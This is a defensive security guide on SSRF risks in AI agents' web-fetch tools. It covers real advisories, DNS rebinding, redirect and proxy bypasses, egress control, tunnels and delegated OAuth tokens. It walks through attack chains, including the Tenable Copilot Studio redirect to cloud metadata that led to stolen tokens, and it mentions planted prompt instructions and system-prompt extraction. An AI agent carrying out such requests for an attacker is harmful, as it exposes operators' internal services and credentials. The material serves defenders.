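According to OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026), the function that recognized private IPv4 addresses in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, missed several special-use ranges, so the fetch tool accepted addresses such as 198.18.0.1. The entry describes the severity as low because an attacker gains something only if the machine can reach a service in one of those ranges, but its numerical scores, 5.3 and 6.9 out of 10, are in the medium band. Version 2026.2.22 fixed the flaw. The developers also moved the range checks for several parts of the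 program into one place, so they no longer had to correct each copy separately.

A programming language's standard functions don't guarantee a complete list of addresses to block either. The MCP Registry, a directory of MCP servers, fetches a file from each publisher's domain to verify who owns it. Its code correctly refused private addresses at connection time, but it relied on the Go language's built-in tests to recognize them. GCVE (2026) records that versions before 1.7.7 still connected to some special IPv6 addresses. Two of these address formats, 6to4 and NAT64, contain an IPv4 address. On a network with equipment that translates between IPv6 and IPv4, such an address could pass the check and lead to a private IPv4 machine.

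A more general weakness of forbidden ranges, according to Wessels and colleagues, is that developers have to predict where others will run their software. A list that covers the usual local addresses may still omit the metadata service of a cloud its author never used.

### A second lookup with a different answer

The owner of a domain decides which address its name server returns and can change it at any time. Owners do this legitimately when they move a website to a new machine. Anyone can register a domain, so Marlow's anonymous visitor could try DNS rebinding without any access to Marlow's systems.

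Miggo describes a flaw, CVE-2026-30858, in an agent's web_fetch tool. The tool looked up the hostname, checked that the address was public, and then passed the original URL to a headless browser (one that runs without a window). The browser looked up the hostname again and connected to whatever address it received. Any user who could direct an agent with web search enabled could use this second lookup to read from services on the server itself. The attack didn't always work the first time, but a user could repeat it.

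Developers use a browser for fetching because many pages are blank until their scripts run. But the browser makes the address check harder to enforce because it looks up addresses itself, follows redirects and loads the scripts and images the page references. Code that checks the URL before passing it to the browser covers only the first of these requests. The developer has to apply the check to every connection the browser makes.

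The same mistake appears in WordPress, the widely used website software. According to its documentation, WordPress's functions for "safe" requests validate the URL to prevent request forgery. Wessels and colleagues found that these functions checked the address but didn't pin it, so DNS rebinding worked. Contrary to the documentation, all but one also followed a redirect. When the researchers reported the rebinding flaw, WordPress closed the report as a duplicate of one from 2017.

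### Connections that bypass the guard

Later OpenClaw versions had a shared guard that pinned the address, but some requests never passed through it. OpenClaw's Microsoft Teams component downloads attachments from the messages it receives. OSV's *GHSA-7qf6-h84j-8fq4* (2026) explains that parts of this component used their own download code instead of the guard, including the part that retried a download after an authentication failure. The flaw scored only 2.3 out of 10 for severity, and version 2026.2.26 sent all these downloads through the guard.

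A developer who tested OpenClaw by asking it to fetch a private address would have seen it correctly refuse and missed the flaw. Such a test would also have missed Pydantic AI's automatic attachment downloads, which happened without a tool call. A review therefore has to find every place where the program opens a connection, including image previews, retries and file imports.

A proxy can bypass the guard even when the code calls the guard correctly. Many companies route outgoing web traffic through a proxy, a server that makes connections for other programs, and set this up with an environment variable. The program gives the proxy a hostname, and the proxy looks it up and connects, so the address the program checked beforehand has no effect on where the request goes.

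Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25446* (2026) reports this problem in OpenClaw up to version 2026.3.1. The guard looked up the name and checked its address, but if the operator had set a proxy variable, the program could discard the connection pinned to that address and use the proxy instead. A user could then reach any internal service that the proxy could reach. Version 2026.3.2 keeps the pinned connection for untrusted URLs and lets operators choose the proxy only for destinations they control.

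An operator could cause this failure without changing the agent's code, by moving the agent to a network that uses a proxy. If company policy requires a proxy, the proxy has to check the address, since it is the last program to look up the hostname.

### A redirect inside Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's service for building custom chat assistants. In 2024, customers could make an assistant send an HTTP request, with a URL and headers they chose, when a user typed a certain phrase. In *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio*, the security company Tenable describes how its researchers tried to reach Azure's metadata service this way.

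Microsoft's Copilot Studio refused the metadata address both in its usual form and as a single decimal number. It also refused a hostname that resolved to the address, so it was evidently checking more than the URL's text. The researchers then had Copilot Studio request a page on their own public server, which replied with a redirect to the metadata address, and Copilot Studio followed it. They had used the same method against Azure AI Studio and Azure ML Studio, where a redirect to the loopback address exposed a page that listed other machines on the network.

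Azure's metadata service at first rejected the redirected request because it refuses any request with an X-Forwarded-For header, which Copilot Studio added automatically. But Copilot Studio also mishandled line breaks in customer-supplied headers, and the researchers used this to keep the automatic header from taking effect. They then obtained the machine's settings in a chat reply, followed by access tokens for Microsoft's internal resources.

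The researchers used a token to find the keys to an internal database. They reported that they could read from and write to the database, although its firewall accepted connections only from Microsoft's addresses. They found no other customer's data, but the infrastructure was shared, so damage to it could have affected many customers.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024) dates the first report to 21 June 2024 and lists versions before 31 July as affected. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it without customers having to do anything. The official CVE-2024-38206 record, reproduced in GCVE (2024), describes the attacker as authenticated. The attacker was a customer using a documented feature, much like Krut with his custom GPT, and the attack involved no planted instruction.

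The Microsoft Learn MCP Server, which gives agents access to Microsoft's documentation, had a similar problem to Copilot Studio. Tenable (2025) reported that a remote attacker without an account could make the server send arbitrary HTTP requests and, in some circumstances, bypass network restrictions.

### Docker Agent's two filters

Docker Agent, a program for building and running AI agents, applies one filter to the URL's text and another to the address. Docker's *Fetch Tool* describes both in unusual detail, including what they miss. The fetch tool sends only GET requests and returns at most 1 MB from each URL.

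The first filter is a list of domains. An operator can list either the hosts the tool may fetch or the hosts it must not fetch, but not both in one configuration. The tool applies the list before it makes any network call, and again to each redirect. An entry for example.com also covers docs.example.com but not badexample.com.

This filter compares text and never looks up a name, so an entry for 10.0.0.0/8 (every address that starts with 10) matches http://10.20.0.15/ but not http://metrics.marlow.internal/. It recognizes an IPv4 address inside an IPv6 one but doesn't convert decimal, hexadecimal or octal formats. Docker tells operators who want to deny a particular address to list its other formats too, or to block it in the network.

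The second filter checks the address when the tool opens the connection. By default it refuses loopback, private and link-local addresses, including the cloud metadata address, whatever the hostname. This also defeats DNS rebinding, because the filter checks the address the tool is about to use. Docker's documented list of refused addresses doesn't include the testing range that OpenClaw missed. The code may refuse more addresses than the documentation lists, but an operator with machines in that range should test whether the filter blocks them.

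Docker Desktop, an application for developers' computers, can send some requests through its own proxy. The proxy then makes the connection, so the address filter doesn't apply. By default, tools with the filter use this route only for hostnames under docker.com and docker.io. Docker Agent also looks up the hostname first and keeps the request on the filtered route if any address returned is private. If the lookup takes longer than two seconds, the request can go to the proxy without this check. Operators can turn off the proxy route with an environment variable.

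Some agents do need internal pages, and for them Docker provides a setting called allow_private_ips, which removes the address filter from direct connections. Its effect depends on the domain list. The table shows what would happen at Marlow if the tool ran on the company's server without a proxy:

| Setting | Public web page | Dashboard, by hostname | Metadata service, by its usual address |
|---|---|---|---|
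| Default, no list | Connects | Address filter refuses | Address filter refuses |
| Default, list allows only the dashboard's hostname | List refuses | Address filter refuses | List refuses |
| allow_private_ips, no list | Connects | Connects | Connects |
| allow_private_ips, list allows only the dashboard's hostname | List refuses | Connects | List refuses |
| allow_private_ips, list blocks the metadata range | Connects | Connects | List refuses |

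Turning on allow_private_ips without a host list lets every user of the agent reach everything the server can, and Docker warns against it. To exclude some private addresses while allowing the rest, Docker suggests a list of blocked hosts, as in the last row. This is less safe than it looks because, with the address filter off, the only remaining check is a text comparison, which a visitor can get past with a hostname that points to the metadata service. A list of allowed hosts fails more safely because it blocks any name or format its author didn't anticipate.

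The allowed entries should still be narrow. One of Docker's examples permits the whole 10.0.0.0/8 range, which at Marlow would let a user open any service in that range by typing its IP address. In the accompanying warning, Docker advises permitting only the specific hosts or ranges that the agent needs. Operators should also use such a list whenever the tool sends login headers.

None of the rows lets the tool open all public pages and the dashboard but nothing else, which is roughly what Marlow's staff assistant needs. Microsoft recommends using separate clients for external and internal requests, each with the strictest policy that suits it. Marlow could give the staff assistant one tool that refuses all internal addresses and another that opens only the wiki and the dashboard.

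### A ready-made library

Developers can get most of the procedure from existing code. Microsoft's free AntiSSRF library checks URLs and connections for programs written in .NET or Node.js (Help Net Security, *Microsoft AntiSSRF open-source library helps block server-side request forgery*, June 2026).

According to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the library's policy component connects to exactly the address it validated and reapplies the whole policy at every redirect. The library's other component, a URL validator, only confirms that a URL belongs to a given domain. It doesn't protect against redirects or DNS-based attacks, so Microsoft limits its use to domains the developer trusts completely. The developer should control the domain and all its subdomains, because an outsider who controls one subdomain could point it at an internal machine.

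The policy component is the right choice for a general fetch tool. Microsoft's *AntiSSRFPolicy Class* lists settings for allowed and denied addresses, required and forbidden headers, and unencrypted HTTP. For internal requests, developers can deny every address they haven't listed. For external requests, Microsoft recommends the option that always uses the latest built-in list of internal and special-use ranges, so a library update can add ranges that earlier versions missed.

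The external policies also add an X-Forwarded-For header to each request that lacks one. The header is a useful second barrier against leaking metadata through SSRF if users can't alter it. According to Microsoft's guide, a service that adds it to all outgoing requests can be sure of never leaking metadata this way, but Copilot Studio added it and still leaked metadata because a user could interfere with the header. Some public websites reject the library's placeholder value, and Microsoft provides a way to turn the header off.

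Microsoft tells developers to treat obvious URLs, requests from their own backend programs, and any text that becomes part of a URL as untrusted. This applies even to agents whose tools seem too limited to need a check. If a tool takes only a workspace name but the code inserts that name into the host part of a URL, whoever supplies the name can choose the destination.

By Microsoft's own account, the library is exhaustively tested. It doesn't yet support Python, the language of Pydantic AI and many other agent tools, so their developers need to use another library or write their own code.

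### How often the check is missing

The most specific figure for agents is still BlueRock's, which classed 36.7% of MCP servers as "potentially vulnerable". Security Horror's *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) traces it to an early 2026 scan of over 7,000 publicly exposed servers, so it represents more than 2,500 servers. The scan did not count break-ins or servers from which someone had retrieved internal data.

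Security Horror's account doesn't explain how BlueRock decided that a server was potentially vulnerable, so it's unclear what the 36.7% measures. Many MCP servers have no tool that accepts a URL. If the 7,000 servers include these, the share among servers that do fetch URLs must be higher than 36.7%.

Automated scans can also overstate the number of flaws. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent searched the code of MCP servers and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed obvious hallucinations, leaving just over 15,000. A third agent, using a different model, checked a random 2,287 of these and accepted only 438 (19%), which people then reviewed by hand. *Rethinking MCP Security* likewise warns that knowledge of MCP risks rests largely on scanners whose reliability is unclear. BlueRock's method may have been more accurate, but its figure is best read as a count of possible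 flaws.

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* reports 4,982 security issues in 2,259 affected servers. This total includes file access, command injection and database flaws as well as SSRF, so it can't be used to check BlueRock's percentage.

The peer-reviewed evidence comes from ordinary web applications. Wessels and colleagues downloaded 30,870 open-source PHP projects from GitHub in 2023, and their analysis program could process 27,078 of them. It searched for places where user input could determine where a server sends a request. The researchers then examined the results by hand and excluded hacking tools, test code and examples, which left 158 routes from user input to a request in real applications. They judged 39 of these trivially exploitable and 18 to be false alarms, and studied the other 101 in more detail.

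Developers almost never used the working defences available to them. Only two applications had a proper defence of their own, and both used a list of allowed destinations. None of the applications checked the address a hostname resolved to. In a separate text search of all the downloaded projects, only four used an HTTP client with SSRF protection, and one of the four was written by the maintainer of one such client.

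These results don't give a rate for AI agents. The projects were all in PHP and predate most agent software, and their developers had abandoned some of them. The analysis also failed on very complex applications, which may have better defences. But few of the PHP projects let users choose where the server sends a request, whereas a general fetch tool exists for that purpose. So the more relevant result for agents is that applications with this feature rarely had a sound defence.

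### Public, internal and permitted

Even a flawless check only distinguishes public addresses from internal ones, and some services with public addresses aren't open to the public. Suppose a supplier's stock system is on the internet but accepts requests only from the address of Marlow's server. The visitor can't open it, but the assistant can, and the check allows the request because the supplier's address is public. The internal database that Tenable reached through Copilot Studio was in a similar position.

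Some organizations own large blocks of public addresses and use them for internal machines. Their firewalls keep outsiders from reaching these machines, but no standard list marks the addresses as internal. The operator has to add them to the forbidden ranges and update those ranges whenever the network changes.

The check also treats all users alike, because it examines only the address. By default it blocks both employees and visitors from the dashboard, and an exception for 10.20.0.15 would give both groups access.

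## Restricting the network the fetch tool runs in

If Marlow moved the fetch tool to a machine outside the company, visitors could no longer use the assistant to open the dashboard or the supplier's stock system, since both grant access based on where a request comes from.

Marlow can also leave the tool inside the network and restrict the machine's outgoing connections. This is egress control, where a rule enforced outside the agent limits which destinations its traffic can reach. Either way, the protection no longer depends on the tool checking every address correctly.

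### Rules that don't depend on the agent's code

An address check protects only the connections that pass through it, and some connections in Pydantic AI and OpenClaw bypassed it. A firewall between the agent's machine and the internal services covers every connection, regardless of which code opens it.

OpenClaw's *Network proxy* makes the same argument for an egress proxy, which refuses connections to forbidden destinations. Instead of relying on every part of the program to get the rules right, the operator maintains one policy, which the proxy applies as it connects.

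Network restrictions help most when the fetch tool is a browser. OpenClaw intercepts its browser's page loads to block private addresses, but its *Browser control risks* lists traffic that can get past the interception, including redirects, a pop-up's first request and some background requests. To block such traffic completely, it tells operators to isolate the machine's outgoing traffic or use a proxy that enforces the policy.

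A program configured to use a proxy may still connect directly. OpenClaw won't start if an operator turns on the proxy without a valid address for it, and it clears the list of destinations exempt from the proxy. But other programs that OpenClaw starts, and code that opens its own low-level connections, may still bypass the proxy. Marlow would therefore also need a firewall rule that lets the agent's machine connect only to the proxy, so that direct connections to anything else fail.

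A firewall elsewhere on the network can't block loopback requests because they never leave the machine, so Marlow's administration API stays exposed as long as it shares a server with the fetch tool. Nor can it block requests to the metadata service, which don't pass through Marlow's routers. Marlow should run the tool on a separate machine that has no cloud role and no other services, or block the loopback and metadata addresses on the machine itself. The proxy must also refuse both addresses, because a proxy on another machine contacts itself when it receives a request for 127.0.0.1.

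OpenClaw provides a command that tests whether a proxy allows requests to a public page and blocks requests to a temporary loopback service. An operator can add other forbidden destinations to the test. The test fails if any of these added destinations returns an HTTP response, but a connection error is inconclusive because the service might have been down. The test should run from the machine and account that the agent uses, since another machine may be subject to different rules.

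The main drawback of egress control is that it also blocks useful work. If the assistant can't reach the dashboard, employees can't ask it for the day's orders. Every internal service they need requires an exception, which someone has to remove once it's no longer needed. OpenClaw also doesn't export its list of forbidden ranges to the proxy, so the operator has to update two lists.

### Four places to run the tool

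The table compares four placements. It assumes that the operator has added no tunnels or other tools that lead to internal services.

| Where the fetch runs | Public pages it can open | Internal services it can open | Who controls the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's servers | All that the provider supports, unless the operator limits the domains | None | Provider |
| Isolated sandbox with public access only | Those the sandbox's settings permit | None | Sandbox's host, within the operator's settings |
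| Operator's network, behind an egress proxy | Those the proxy permits | Those the proxy permits | Operator |
| Operator's network, unrestricted | All | All that accept requests from the machine | Operator, who has set no limit |

Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* states that its web_fetch tool runs on Anthropic's servers. Google's URL context tool, which reads web pages for Gemini models, supports only publicly accessible URLs, according to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *urlContext gemini api tool does not seem to work via API*.

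An operator can't tell from a fetch tool's name which network it runs in. In the Claude Desktop application, Anthropic classes Web Fetch as client-side traffic, so the request starts on the customer's side and a list of allowed hosts restricts where it can go. An organization that moved from the API to the desktop application could therefore open a route to its internal network, even though the tool is still called "web fetch".

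Some companies give a hosted agent access to a private service by adding the agent provider's IP addresses to the service's allowlist. Other customers' agents may send requests from the same addresses, and the service would accept those too.

Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes the second placement. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run commands without access to the rest of the host's systems. Google Cloud's sandbox has no network access until the operator lists permitted domains, and even then it can query only public internet locations by default. It contains no ambient credentials. If the operator attaches cloud storage, the sandbox gets a token limited to the configured directories, which the agent can then access without a network route.

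For the third placement, Cloudflare publishes a template that runs an agent's tools in the customer's Cloudflare account. According to Cloudflare's *Run Claude Managed Agents in a sandbox*, outgoing traffic passes through proxies the customer configures, which can restrict domains or run the customer's own code on each request. The template can also connect agents to private services without exposing them to the internet. Although the sandbox runs outside the customer's office, it has the same kind of access as a machine on the internal network, so the proxy's rules matter just as much.

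The fourth placement is easy to create by accident. It results when an operator installs an agent on an ordinary company server and sets no rules for its traffic.

### Who sets the rules in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs the model and the software around it, while the agent's tools run in an environment the customer chooses. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* lists the network reach of a cloud environment as "Anthropic's egress controls" and that of a self-hosted sandbox as "Your network policy".

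In a cloud environment, Anthropic runs each session in its own sandbox, and the customer chooses one of two network modes. Limited networking permits only the hosts in allowed_hosts, a list that starts empty, plus optional groups such as package download sites. Unrestricted networking permits any host on the internet except those on a general safety blocklist. Anthropic recommends limited networking unless the agent must reach sites that the customer can't list in advance. It also warns that "Model behavior is not a security control", because an agent may try another way after a site blocks it.

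The allowed_hosts list also restricts web_fetch, although that tool runs outside the sandbox. A host that a customer adds for web_fetch therefore becomes open to commands in the sandbox too. Matching is exact, so an entry for example.com doesn't cover www.example.com, and *.example.com covers the subdomains but not example.com itself. The fetch tool also has a separate domain filter, and Anthropic stated in documentation for an earlier version that an entry for example.com in that filter automatically included docs.example.com. A customer who copied entries from one list to the other could permit more or less than intended.

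In a self-hosted environment, the customer runs a program called a worker. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, a request goes through these steps:

1. The customer creates a session, and Anthropic puts it in a queue.
2. The worker connects to Anthropic and collects the session.
3. Claude, running at Anthropic, requests a tool call.
4. The worker runs the call on the customer's machine and sends the result back.

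The worker makes only outgoing HTTPS connections, so a firewall that blocks all incoming traffic doesn't prevent any of this. If Marlow put a worker on its server and connected the agent to its public chat, a visitor's message could cause a command to run inside the network without anyone outside opening a connection to Marlow.

Anthropic's *Security model* says that self-hosting customers' own cloud network and firewall rules determine what the sandbox can reach, and it recommends limiting outgoing traffic to the endpoints their tools need. The accompanying warning is about a compromised tool contacting outside hosts, but at Marlow, restricting access to internal hosts matters at least as much.

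When a customer self-hosts the environment, the web_fetch tool still runs on Anthropic's servers, and the environment doesn't limit it. The internal risk comes mainly from the bash tool, which runs any command the model writes, including one that requests a URL. Turning off web_fetch wouldn't protect the dashboard, because web_fetch can't reach it and bash still could. Anthropic enables both tools by default when a customer includes the standard toolset.

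### A tunnel to one named service

A self-hosted sandbox starts with all of its machine's access, which the operator then restricts, while a tunnel gives access only to services that are added one at a time.

Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes a way to connect an agent to MCP servers in a private network. The customer runs two programs inside the network. One opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, which carries the encrypted traffic. The other is a proxy that sends each request to the right MCP server. Each exposed server has its own hostname under the tunnel's domain and a route that the customer configures. If Marlow created a route only for its wiki's MCP server, a request through the tunnel could not go directly to the dashboard, even if both servers were on the same network.

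The tunnel's proxy also checks IP addresses. Unlike a public fetch tool, it accepts private addresses by default, and Anthropic tells customers to add any other range explicitly. The dashboard has a private address, so this check wouldn't keep a request away from it, but the fixed routes do.

A tunnel still carries every operation the MCP server offers, including deleting customer accounts if the server can do that as well as read them. The tunnel doesn't log in to the server, so Anthropic makes the customer responsible for setting up OAuth, a standard way to grant access without sharing a password. Anthropic offers tunnels as a research preview and may change or withdraw them.

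OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* works similarly. A program inside the customer's network collects requests and forwards them to a configured server. The tunnel can also make ordinary HTTP requests through a component called Harpoon. The customer gives each permitted target a label and chooses which HTTP methods callers may use. Callers select a label and can't choose an arbitrary host. OpenAI describes Harpoon as "not a general-purpose proxy", and this limit makes it safer than a fetch tool on the same machine.

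### Separate tools for public pages and internal services

Marlow's assistants need internal access to read today's orders, but not to open pages that users mention. Only opening those pages requires a free choice of URL, so Marlow can give each job its own tool and avoid combining internal access with a destination chosen by the user.

On Claude Managed Agents, the public assistant would use web_fetch for public pages. Marlow would turn off bash and the other built-in tools, and add the order lookup proposed earlier as a custom tool. Anthropic's *Tools* explains that the customer specifies what operations a custom tool offers. Claude sends a structured request, and the customer's code runs it. Marlow's code would contain the order system's address, so a visitor could try other order numbers but could not direct the tool to the dashboard.

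The staff assistant would be a separate agent that only logged-in employees can message. It would also have web_fetch, plus one tool to search the wiki and one to read the dashboard. A worker inside Marlow's network could run the two internal tools, or Marlow could reach them through a tunnel. Marlow should turn off bash here as well. A firewall should limit the worker to the wiki, the dashboard and Anthropic's service, in case a flaw in an internal tool lets someone change where it sends requests.

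Anthropic advises developers to combine related operations into one tool with an action parameter, because models choose more reliably among fewer tools. This is good advice when everyone who can direct the agent is allowed to use every operation. It would be risky for Marlow's administration API, where one combined tool would let anyone who is allowed to look up a customer also request a deletion. Marlow would be better off with separate tools, even if the model sometimes picks the wrong one.

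The visitor's excess is what the tool can open but the visitor may not, and it shows how much the split helps. The table assumes that the employee is in the office. Its first row repeats the earlier worst case, with a shared wiki token and a server that answers plain metadata requests. In the second row, a firewall sends all traffic through a proxy that permits only public pages, the wiki and the dashboard, so the tool can no longer reach its own machine's loopback and metadata addresses.

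| Marlow's setup | Visitor's excess | Employee's excess |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant, unrestricted network | 5: dashboard, administration API, wiki, metadata service, cloud storage | 3: administration API, metadata service, cloud storage |
| One assistant behind the proxy | 2: dashboard, wiki | 0 |
| Separate public and staff assistants with split tools | 0 | 0 |

The proxy blocks everyone's access to the most dangerous items. But visitors can still reach the two services that Marlow permitted for its staff, because the proxy can't distinguish visitors' requests from staff requests. The split blocks that access too, as long as the order tool returns only what Marlow meant to give visitors and visitors can't message the staff assistant.

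Even with the tools split, the staff assistant can both read the wiki and open public URLs, so someone might plant an instruction for it to send wiki text to an outside site. Marlow could reduce this risk by limiting the staff assistant's web_fetch to a list of domains, or by leaving public browsing to the public assistant.

### What a network rule can miss

A network rule covers the fetch tool's connection to a service, but that service may then open a second connection. Suppose Marlow's wiki creates link previews by fetching any URL that a reader supplies. With the single assistant behind the proxy, a visitor could ask it to fetch the preview page with an internal address in the page's URL. The proxy would allow the request because it goes to the wiki, and the wiki would fetch the internal page from its own place in the network. If the wiki's server runs in the cloud, has a role and answers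 plain metadata requests, the visitor's excess rises from 2 to at least 3.

The earlier test can account for this. Let D be the destinations that the network rule permits, and let T(s) be everything that service s will fetch for a caller. The tool's full reach is then:

F = D ∪ T(s₁) ∪ T(s₂) ∪ …

The union covers every service in D that fetches URLs. If one of them can reach another service that fetches URLs, the operator also has to add whatever the second service can reach. A narrow wiki tool avoids the problem if it offers only search, without previews.

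A tunnel can fail in the same way. If the named service behind it is *mcp-server-fetch*, that server will request any URL its caller supplies. An auditor who read only the list of routes would see one permitted service and miss that callers can reach the rest of the network through it.

Cloudflare's template lets agents fetch pages through hosted browsers from its Browser Run service. The browser makes those connections instead of the sandbox, so an operator should check whether the sandbox's egress rules also apply to them.

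Rules based on hostnames can become outdated. Most firewalls work with IP addresses, so the firewall or an administrator has to look up the address for each hostname. If the service later moves, the rule may block its new address and keep permitting the old one, which could by then belong to another machine. More frequent lookups shorten the time a rule is out of date but don't eliminate it.

A proxy can do the lookup for each request, which avoids this delay. But a permitted name can still point to an internal machine, so OpenClaw advises against hostname allowlists unless the operator fully trusts the lookup. If Marlow needs such a list for public sites, the proxy should check the name and refuse internal addresses. For an internal service such as the dashboard, the proxy should permit only the expected address and port.

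With HTTPS, a proxy usually sees the host but not the path, because the rest of the request is encrypted. It can block or allow the whole wiki, but it can't allow the holiday policy and block the salary page unless Marlow also lets it decrypt the traffic.

Network rules also usually can't distinguish one user's requests from another's. Adding credentials at the proxy doesn't change this. Cloudflare's template can attach a login to a request without exposing it to the agent, so a user can't copy the password out of the chat. But if the proxy attaches the wiki's login to every request from a shared assistant, visitors can read the wiki just as they could with the shared token.

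To set separate network controls for each session, operators can give each one its own sandbox, as the earlier version of Anthropic's self-hosting guide recommends. Marlow's software could then run an employee's session in a sandbox that can reach the dashboard and a visitor's session in one that can't. For untrusted code, Anthropic also suggests a separate workspace and environment for each trust boundary, so that code in one sandbox can't use its key to access another user's sessions.

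This works well for a few groups with clearly different access. It becomes impractical when permissions differ by page or by customer record, because firewall rules can't express those differences. If two employees use identical sandboxes, the dashboard still can't identify which of them prompted a request.

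## Passing the user's own permissions to the internal service

Marlow's wiki lets every employee read the holiday policy, but only the personnel department can read the salary review. A firewall can't apply that rule to requests from the staff assistant, but the wiki can if each request carries delegated identity, which is proof of which user the assistant is acting for.

### What a shared account hides

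Operators often connect an agent to an internal service through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Marlow's shared wiki token belongs to such an account. If the account can open the salary review, the assistant can show the review to any employee. If the account can't open it, the personnel department can't use the assistant to read its own pages.

Marlow could program the assistant to check each user's permissions before it uses the shared account. The wiki wouldn't need to change, but Marlow would have to copy the wiki's rules into the assistant and update the copy whenever someone changed jobs. A mistake in the copy could expose any page the account can open. With delegated identity, the wiki applies its own rules to each request.

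| | Shared service account | Delegated identity |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the wiki can identify | The assistant | The employee and the assistant |
| What the wiki can check | Whether the assistant's account may open the page | Whether this employee may open the page |
| What the wiki's log records | The assistant read the page | The assistant read the page for this employee |

Delegated identity also makes incidents easier to investigate. Suppose salary figures leak, and the wiki's log shows that the assistant opened the salary review eleven times that week. With a shared account, investigators have to match those times against the chat logs, which may not show who prompted each read if several employees were using the assistant at once. With delegated identity, the wiki's log records the employee behind each read. Marlow can also block one employee at the wiki without switching off the assistant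 for everyone else.

### One wiki page, step by step

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, internet standard RFC 8693) specifies how a program can trade one token for another. A token is a piece of text, usually signed, that an authorization server issues and a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. At Marlow, the authorization server would be part of the staff login system, and engineers would have to set up the wiki to accept its tokens.

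Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant what the holiday policy says:

1. The employee logs in to the chat. The authorization server gives the chat software a token that identifies the employee and is meant only for the assistant.
2. The model calls the wiki tool with the name of the page.
3. The software finds the session that led to the call and sends two tokens to the authorization server. The subject token identifies the employee, and the actor token identifies the assistant. The request also names the wiki as the target and asks for permission to read.
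4. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether the assistant may act for this employee. The employee's token can include a field, may_act, that names a program with permission to do so.
5. The authorization server issues a new token for the wiki.
6. The software requests the page from the wiki and puts the new token in a header.
7. The wiki checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for the wiki. It then looks up whether the employee may read the page, returns it and logs both names.

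The new token could contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| aud (audience) | The wiki | Other services should reject the token |
| sub (subject) | The employee | The wiki applies this person's permissions |
| act (actor) | The staff assistant | The wiki can log the assistant or set stricter rules for it |
| scope | Read | The assistant can't edit pages with this token, even if the employee can |
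| exp (expiry) | One minute from now | A stolen copy soon stops working |

The one-minute lifetime comes from an example by Jones and colleagues, and the standard doesn't set a limit. They also point out that the authorization server should check which program is requesting an exchange. Otherwise, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for tokens to other services.

If the same employee asks for the salary review, the exchange succeeds but the wiki refuses the request in the last step, because it looks up the permissions for that page. The token's scope is only "read", so a wiki that checked nothing else would return the salary review too.

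Suppose Marlow had kept a single assistant for everyone, and a visitor asks it for the holiday policy. The visitor has no staff login, so the software lacks the subject token that the standard requires for an exchange. The software should stop and report that the page needs a login. If it instead uses a service account whenever a user's token is missing, the visitor gets the page and faces looser checks than an employee with a valid login. Marlow should test this case, because engineers could easily introduce the flaw by adding a fallback to keep the assistant working during a login outage.

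The earlier test gives the same result. For user p, the wiki tool can do only W(p) ∩ S, where W(p) is what p's own account may do in the wiki and S is what the token's scope permits. An employee in the office can already do everything in W(p) directly, so W(p) is within R(p) and the tool adds nothing to their excess. Marlow still has to decide whether to grant this access to employees at home.

### Acting for a user and acting as the user

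A program can also make the exchange without an actor token. The new token then identifies only the employee, so the wiki can't distinguish the assistant from the employee's own browser. Jones and colleagues call this "impersonation" and use "delegation" when the token identifies both the employee and the assistant.

Either version keeps the employee from reading the salary review, but delegation gives Marlow better records. Suppose a page contains a planted instruction that makes the assistant open 400 wiki pages in an employee's session. The wiki returns them all because the employee has permission to read them. With impersonation, it looks in the log as if the employee read 400 pages in a few minutes. With delegation, the log lists the assistant as the reader, which should lead investigators to the chat and the planted text. Marlow could also limit how many pages the assistant may read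 for one person in an hour.

Sending an actor token doesn't guarantee a delegation token, because the authorization server decides whether to issue one. Marlow should check that the tokens it gets include the act field.

When one agent calls another, the token can list agents that the internal service isn't supposed to consider when deciding on access. If the staff assistant calls a separate search agent, which then calls the wiki, the token can list both. Under the standard, the wiki is supposed to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, which is the search agent. The staff assistant is listed only for information. If Marlow wants to bar the staff assistant from some part of the wiki, it has to apply that rule earlier, when the search agent asks for its token.

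A token that covers several services can also grant too much access, because its permissions apply to all of them. If the assistant requests one token with "read" and "delete" permissions for the wiki and the administration API, it is asking for permission to delete on both, even if it only needs to delete old wiki pages. It should request a separate token for each service.

Canceling the employee's original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens the assistant already obtained with it. This hardly matters if those tokens expire after a minute, but if they last a day, an employee Marlow dismissed in the morning could still have a working token in the afternoon.

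### Taking the identity from the login session

A tool call is text that the model wrote, so it isn't evidence of who is asking. If the wiki tool took the user's name as an argument, a visitor who typed "I'm the head of personnel" might get the model to fill in that person's name, and the software would then use that person's permissions instead of the visitor's. The tool should accept only the page name, and the software should add the user's identity from the login session after the model has written the call.

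The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* applies this rule to state handles. A state handle is an identifier, such as a shopping cart number, that an MCP server gives out and later gets back as a tool argument. The document forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing the data under the user's ID together with the handle, and taking the user's ID from the verified token. If a visitor then guesses another customer's cart number, the server looks for that number among the visitor's own carts and finds nothing.

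The model shouldn't see the tokens either. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an Internet-Draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), would prohibit giving the model any credentials, because a planted instruction could make it reveal them. A user could also ask for them. If Marlow put the shared wiki token in the system prompt, a visitor who extracted the prompt could use the token without the assistant, provided they had another way to connect to the wiki.

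Some jobs run when nobody is logged in, such as a summary of wiki changes every morning. Jones and colleagues let the authorization server issue a refresh token, which a program can use to obtain new access tokens after the original login expires, so the assistant could keep acting for an absent employee. A shared account is safe when everyone who receives its output may see everything it can read, so for a summary that goes to the whole staff, Marlow would do better with a service account that can read only the pages open to every employee.

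### Why forwarding the user's token is unsafe

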